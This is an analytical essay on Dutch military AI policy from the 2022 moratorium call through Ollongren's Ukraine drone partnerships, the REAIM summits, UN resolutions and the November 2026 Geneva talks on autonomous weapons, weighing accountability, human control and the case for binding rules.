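They argued mainly that the harm would fall disproportionately on historically marginalised communities, and that talk of "innovation" obscured this. On its page *Alliance Against Military AI*, Waag, an Amsterdam research organisation and one of the signatories, connects this fear to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Waag called for an immediate stop and did not mention the conditions for ending it.

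Neither the April answers nor the June letter mentions the open letter, but in June 2022 the ministers had given the Tweede Kamer reasons that count against a moratorium. They said that allies and opponents were using more autonomous weapons, that this shortened reaction times, and that the Netherlands had to be able to defend its units and vital infrastructure. They also described safeguards: a legal review of every new weapon, standards for documenting how an algorithm works, and audits.

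These reasons are strong for air defence. The moratorium, as ECNL summarised it, would have stopped work on missile defence and even on maintenance software, a halt that is hard to justify by the risk of discrimination. TNO's procedure can also only be applied to a concrete system, so halting all development could delay the safeguards that the signatories wanted.

But military necessity does not resolve the objection about timing. The signatories wanted the safeguards first, yet in June 2022 the defence ministry was still developing its standards for algorithms, and a year later the ministers told the Tweede Kamer that it would keep working on its policy. The government could have paused only the software that identifies or ranks people, and continued with air defence and maintenance. The ministers did not explain why this limited pause would be unacceptable.

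They had no full answer on discrimination either. They accepted that human rights law governs lethal force outside armed conflict and sets stricter requirements there, and they promised good data governance. But the legal review they described tests weapons, and they did not promise a human rights assessment of software that analyses data about a population. Keeping a person in charge does not solve the problem if that person sees only the people the software has flagged. TNO's *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop* (2024) later listed discrimination against specific population groups among the problems that can arise. By June 2026, a civil-society coalition had warned that Israel's AI targeting tools in Gaza might help to hide international crimes behind apparent objectivity, as reported in JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026).

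The argument that a treaty needs the military powers to take part carries little weight here, because the signatories were asking the Netherlands to restrain its own development. A Dutch pause could have protected people from Dutch errors, even though it would not have protected anyone from Russian weapons. The signatories did not get what they wanted from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 with exemptions for military, defence and national security purposes.

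## Ollongren on the war in Ukraine, and the agreements since 2023

A year after nine organisations asked the Dutch government for a moratorium on military AI, Ollongren took three Dutch drone technology companies, DeltaQuad, Avalor AI and AEC Skyline, to Ukraine to find partners. The two-day visit ended in Kyiv on 20 March 2024. According to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch providing Ukraine with F-16 ammunition, drones, minister says* (2024), she announced €350 million in aid, of which €200 million was for reconnaissance drones and the rest for air-to-ground missiles for F-16s. The companies discussed how to increase Ukraine's production, and the Dutch defence ministry announced several industrial contracts.

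### Dutch software for Ukrainian drones

Ollongren explained the idea in remarks that Censor.NET took from Radio Liberty and published under the title *Ukrainian drone manufacturers can cooperate with Dutch IT companies to modernize drones*. She said a Ukrainian company that built drones could work with a Dutch company that improved them with AI, and the product would adapt to needs at the front. She called this a "win-win situation" that would make Ukraine "stronger and resilient in response to Russia's way of war", according to IRW, a research group on remote warfare at Utrecht University, which cited a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS from the week before. IRW also wrote of "deadlier drones", but did not attribute that phrase to her.

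Ollongren was open about what the Netherlands would gain. When the country joined the coalition that Ukraine and Latvia had set up to supply drones, she had spoken only of Ukraine's needs and of using "the latest technology" (Ukrinform, *Netherlands joins coalition to supply Ukraine with drones*). In Kyiv she added that drone technology had developed "more quickly than anybody would have anticipated" and that the Dutch forces had to learn from it. After visiting two Ukrainian drone makers, she wrote on X about "lessons learned for our own armed forces" (Ukrinform, *Dutch defense chief visits two Ukrainian drone producers*).

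Avalor AI had its own reason to go to Ukraine, since the war could provide combat data it lacked. Its founder, Maurits Korthals Altes, had told an IRW symposium in 2022 that drone swarms trained only in simulation because the company had no data that captured the unpredictability of live combat. But governments had warned in the Call to Action against adopting AI too early, and software that has flown only in simulation gets its first real test near people it could kill. Ukraine may reasonably accept that risk because it was short of ammunition and people also die while it waits, but the advantage to Dutch companies does not add to that justification.

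### The Utrecht criticism

IRW researchers Lauren Gould, Linde Arentze and Marijn Hoijtink had traced Avalor AI back to Project SPEAR. For that project, the Dutch defence ministry in 2019 brought together the vehicle maker Milrem Robotics, the army's robotics unit, TNO and a start-up called Tective to develop autonomous drone swarms to accompany an unmanned ground vehicle. Some start-ups were reluctant to see their technology used in weapons. One entrepreneur said in 2022, "I do not want the drones we deliver to be weaponized", but admitted to being unsure of having any say in it. The ministry reassured such partners that their work would have uses beyond direct combat and that full autonomy was never on the agenda.

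IRW thought the Ukrainian contract showed that greater autonomy and lethality were not ruled out once an opportunity arose. It also argued that each additional commercial partner makes it less clear who is responsible for the harm, and harder for those who benefit to feel responsible for it.

The point about responsibility is stronger. Suppose a Ukrainian drone with Dutch software hits an ambulance. Ukraine has to answer for the attack, but the fault may lie in an update that a Dutch company sent the week before, under a contract that a Dutch minister helped to arrange. The legal review that Ollongren described to parliament in 2022 is for weapons of the Dutch armed forces, and it is not obvious that anyone in the Netherlands would review the software in a Ukrainian drone. Such a review could, for example, be part of export licensing.

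There is less evidence on autonomy. IRW described the drones as "independent", in quotation marks, but the word could mean that a drone keeps flying when an enemy jams its radio link or that it chooses whom to attack. Jamming gives Ukraine a strong reason to want the first kind. In April 2026 two D66 members asked ministers about a Ukrainian AI hub for drones that resist electronic warfare, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Jagtenberg en El Boujdaini* (2026). Nobody can call off a drone without a link, so the first kind of independence makes the second more tempting.

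There is no known reply to IRW from Ollongren or the ministry.

IRW also doubted that Ukraine gained much, because drones only partly replaced the artillery it lacked. That objection is less convincing now that the Netherlands has allocated €248 million to make drones for Ukraine in both countries, on top of an earlier €135 million, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *A look at the Defence news 13-19 April* (2026). The Dutch company VDL Defentec and Ukraine's GreentechHarvest are to build two types of drone in the Limburg town of Born. In September 2026, parliament's defence committee asked how the cabinet handles the risks when it develops, buys and deploys unmanned systems. The ministers answered on 15 October in the Dutch government's letter *Risico's en regulering van onbemenste systemen en AI* (2026).

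### The Finnish interview

Ollongren attended the Helsinki Roundtable on AI and International Security on 13 March 2025, eight months after she left the Dutch defence ministry. The Finnish foreign ministry and Aalto University organised the invitation-only event to strengthen cooperation between democratic countries, according to the foreign ministry's *Finland to host high-level event on artificial intelligence and international security* (2025). Ollongren was no longer a minister and not yet an EU official, so her comments to the broadcaster MTV Uutiset around that time are the clearest evidence of her personal views. The MTV Uutiset article is in Finnish and combines direct quotations with paraphrase and the reporter's own remarks.

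Her first point was that AI is easy to copy once someone has access to it, which she saw as a clear risk compared with nuclear weapons. She said it can then end up with malicious actors, "state or non-state". The reporter added that terrorists and AI weapons are a bad combination, and that nuclear weapons are at least complex, expensive and slow to make.

The comparison is sound but limited. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which others can track, while copying a program leaves no such material to track. An AI weapon also needs hardware, but this is often an ordinary commercial product. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) mentions a Russian drone, steered by a chip from the American company Nvidia, that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. However, easy copying is also an argument against relying on treaties, since militias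 that have signed no treaty can download targeting software. The risk of copying also applies to Ollongren's own project of March 2024, because Russian troops can pick up a crashed drone and study what is on it.

She was impressed by how quickly Ukraine's forces developed, used and adapted their technology. "We now think in weeks", she said, whereas weapons developers normally think years ahead. She did not discuss how this speed affects the safeguards she had described as minister. If a legal review and its tests take three months and the developers change the software every three weeks, the reviewers approve a version that is four updates old. A ministry that wants Ukraine's speed would have to test continuously, with automated checks, and set a rule for which changes require a new review, since small ones may not matter.

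The reporter wrote that Israel had reportedly used AI to help find targets in Gaza and that civilians had died in the strikes. Ollongren answered that in such a case either the weapon system was not good enough or the programming of the algorithms had failed. She said strikes had to be precise enough that civilians did not become targets.

This is the least convincing thing she said in the interview. A program can identify a fighter correctly, and a commander can then decide to bomb the fighter's home at night with the family inside. The software has not failed, and greater precision would not help, because the bomb hit where the commander intended. Approving a list of targets without looking at it is also a human failure. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) counts only some of the automated tools that Israel used in Gaza as AI. Ollongren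 looked for the fault in the machine and left out the human judgement that the Dutch government had made central to its policy while she was minister. She may have said more about this than the reporter printed.

### Separate rules or existing law

According to the reporter's paraphrase, Ollongren thought AI warfare needed separate regulation to prevent needless civilian casualties and make responsibility clearer, although she recognised that this was extremely difficult in the current geopolitical situation. The article does not mention whether she meant a treaty, or which uses of AI the rules should cover.

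Foreign Minister Elina Valtonen, who hosted the roundtable, told MTV that international law, and humanitarian law in particular, already provides a good framework because the laws of war apply whatever the weapon. She granted that it can be hard to tell whether a person, an AI or some combination made a decision, but said that people are always responsible. In her opening speech, *Opening Remarks by Minister Elina Valtonen at the Helsinki Roundtable on AI* (Valtonen, 2025), she said that armed forces must always use AI in accordance with human rights and humanitarian law. She also acknowledged that technology often outpaces politics, and called for international cooperation on AI governance.

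Valtonen is right that no army can escape the law by buying software. But her answer that people are responsible is less helpful after something has gone wrong, because it does not establish which person is responsible. An investigator cannot find out if nobody was required to record what the program proposed and how long the operator looked at it. Existing law does not specify how long an armed force must keep such records, how often it must test software that changes, or who pays when everyone took reasonable care. Rules on those subjects would add to existing law, even if the principle behind them is old.

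For that reason, Ollongren's position in 2025 was probably less of a break with Dutch policy than the word "separate" suggests. In 2023 the government also wanted agreements based on existing law, and its proposed ban on some autonomous weapons would mostly have spelled out that law. Separate rules can likewise spell out existing law for AI in general. But the government wanted to build support first and promised no particular rules on military AI outside the UN talks on autonomous weapons. As minister, Ollongren referred questions about a treaty to Hoekstra's answers. In the interview, if the paraphrase is accurate, she gave her own view that the existing rules were not enough.

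She has made no known public statement on military AI from either of her EU posts. The closest is a keynote speech on AI and human rights at a seminar in Copenhagen in October 2025, printed in the Asia-Europe Foundation's *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She said that AI must always remain guided "by human judgment, by democratic oversight, and by ethical standards", and that it was wrong to pit regulation against innovation. She praised the EU's AI Act at length without mentioning that it exempts military uses. When she spoke of people who "weaponised" AI, she meant deepfakes and disinformation.

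Her mandate would have allowed her to say more, because the Special Representative also contributes to EU policy on compliance with humanitarian law, according to EEAS's *Introducing the EUSR for Human Rights*. But a Special Representative speaks for positions that the member states have agreed on, and a seminar co-organised by China's foreign ministry was an awkward place to raise targeting software. Her silence on the subject therefore does not show that she changed her mind.

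### Three summits and two UN resolutions

The second REAIM summit took place in Seoul in September 2024, two months after Ollongren left office. It produced the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text on explainable, traceable and reliable systems, human involvement and data management. Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans and Foreign Minister David van Weel told the Tweede Kamer in a December 2025 letter that 61 countries had endorsed it. The third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, ended with Pathways to Action, which contains 20 principles. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it on the day. Ten more had joined by the time the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its list.

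| Summit | Document | Endorsing countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | more than 50 | endorsed | endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | endorsed | did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35, later 45 | did not endorse | did not endorse |

Delegates in A Coruña gave Reuters two explanations for the drop. Tensions between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were also uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Three summits are too few to separate the two effects, but the second is a problem for the Dutch strategy of gathering support first and agreeing on firmer rules later. The A Coruña principles were still mild. They included clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing, training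 and the exchange of information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". According to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report also recommended that armed forces document how they reach decisions when they use automated weapons, a record that investigators would need.

The text also gained support from Austria, which had not joined in The Hague, and from Finland and Ukraine. Ukraine's endorsement matters because it uses AI-enabled weapons every day.

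At the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea had more success. In 2024 a large majority of the General Assembly adopted their resolution affirming that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General for a report, which came out in June 2025. A second resolution that year led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. According to the Asser Institute (2026), participants increasingly recognised that decision support raises urgent questions of its own, and the researcher Marta Bo welcomed the move beyond autonomous weapons. The Dutch government had given the same reason for starting REAIM, so it can fairly claim to have changed the subject of the discussion, although the resolutions don't oblige anyone to act on decision support.

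The Global Commission, the expert body that the Netherlands launched at the 2023 summit, went further in its report of September 2025. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, summarised its red lines at an event described in UNODA's *Responsible by Design* (2025). She said that AI must not select and engage targets autonomously, and that states must keep it out of nuclear decision-making. The commissioners also called for a permanent international dialogue and a legally binding instrument to ensure that humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

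Taken literally, the first red line is stricter than Dutch policy, which would allow an autonomous gun against drones if people had set suitable limits beforehand. The nuclear proposal looks more achievable because it concerns a single decision that states can describe exactly. However, no government will let rivals inspect its command system to check compliance. HCSS (2026), which runs the commission's secretariat, said that the A Coruña document refers to the report. Brekelmans and Van Weel wrote that the defence ministry was studying how to carry out the recommendations for armed forces.

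### Brekelmans and the prisoner's dilemma

In his speech at A Coruña, Brekelmans argued, as Ollongren had in 2023, that military AI can limit harm to civilians and protect a country's own troops. He also warned, as her statement had not, that AI can misidentify targets, amplify errors, blur accountability and escalate a conflict. He called it unacceptable to leave life-and-death decisions to machines without human control. He was cautious about rules, saying that "regulation must be practical" and that geopolitics matters. By then he and Van Weel were carrying out a motion from December 2024 that called for international norms only "if possible". In 2019, Koopmans and colleagues had asked for efforts towards binding rules.

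He told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". In that model, each of two states does better without restrictions, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had accepted them. If military AI fits this model, a voluntary declaration cannot help much, because each state still gains by ignoring it. States would need an agreement with a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating.

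This dilemma doesn't apply to much of what the governments discussed at A Coruña, though. An army that tests its software and trains the users is less likely to shoot at its own troops or waste missiles on farm vehicles, so it benefits even if Russia does neither. The dilemma does apply to limits that give up a military advantage, such as a ban on drones that attack without a radio link. The absence of the United States and China is a serious obstacle to such limits, but it doesn't justify delaying measures like testing and training.

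### How far the weapons had moved

Brekelmans opened with Operation Spiderweb of 1 June 2025, in which 117 Ukrainian drones took off from under the roofs of small houses in Russia. He said that AI had trained them to recognise strategic bombers, and that they navigated autonomously, identified their targets and struck. He did not mention whether a person approved each attack, so it is unclear where the operation falls on AIV and CAVV's scale. Humanitarian law is easy to apply to this example, because a bomber on a military airfield is hard to mistake for anything else and few civilians live nearby.

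In an earlier and harder case, in 2024, a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, probably the first time that such drones killed people, according to the Asser Institute. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI picked the targets and that whoever launched the swarm could expect nothing in the chosen area to survive. Under the Dutch position, the lawfulness of such a weapon depends on whether the person who chose the area had good grounds to believe that it contained no civilians, and whether those grounds would still hold when the drones arrived.

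Hoekstra had said in February 2023 that governments were in time. For this kind of weapon they had perhaps a year or two, and by the start of 2024 the Call to Action was the only summit text they had agreed on. In October 2022 Ollongren had warned about a system that escapes human control and picks its own targets, but the swarm near Bakhmut had not escaped control. People launched it deliberately and wanted it to choose its targets.

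### Geneva, November 2026

The Dutch ministers had insisted that a ban on autonomous weapons belonged in the CCW. The Netherlands chaired the CCW's expert group from 2024 to 2026, and states met at a review conference in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Midway through, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Far fewer states had endorsed any REAIM document.

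But the conference decides by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open, Løvold reported from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). American opposition also helped weaken the text, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

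Ollongren had told MTV that geopolitics made new rules extremely difficult, and she was right. The outcome also supports Belhaj's view that willing states should start without the rest. Hoekstra and Ollongren both objected that a ban needs nearly everyone, and this still has some force, because a treaty among the 98 states would not stop Russian drones. But it could give those states common rules for the weapons they build, buy and supply to one another, including any made at the factory in Born.
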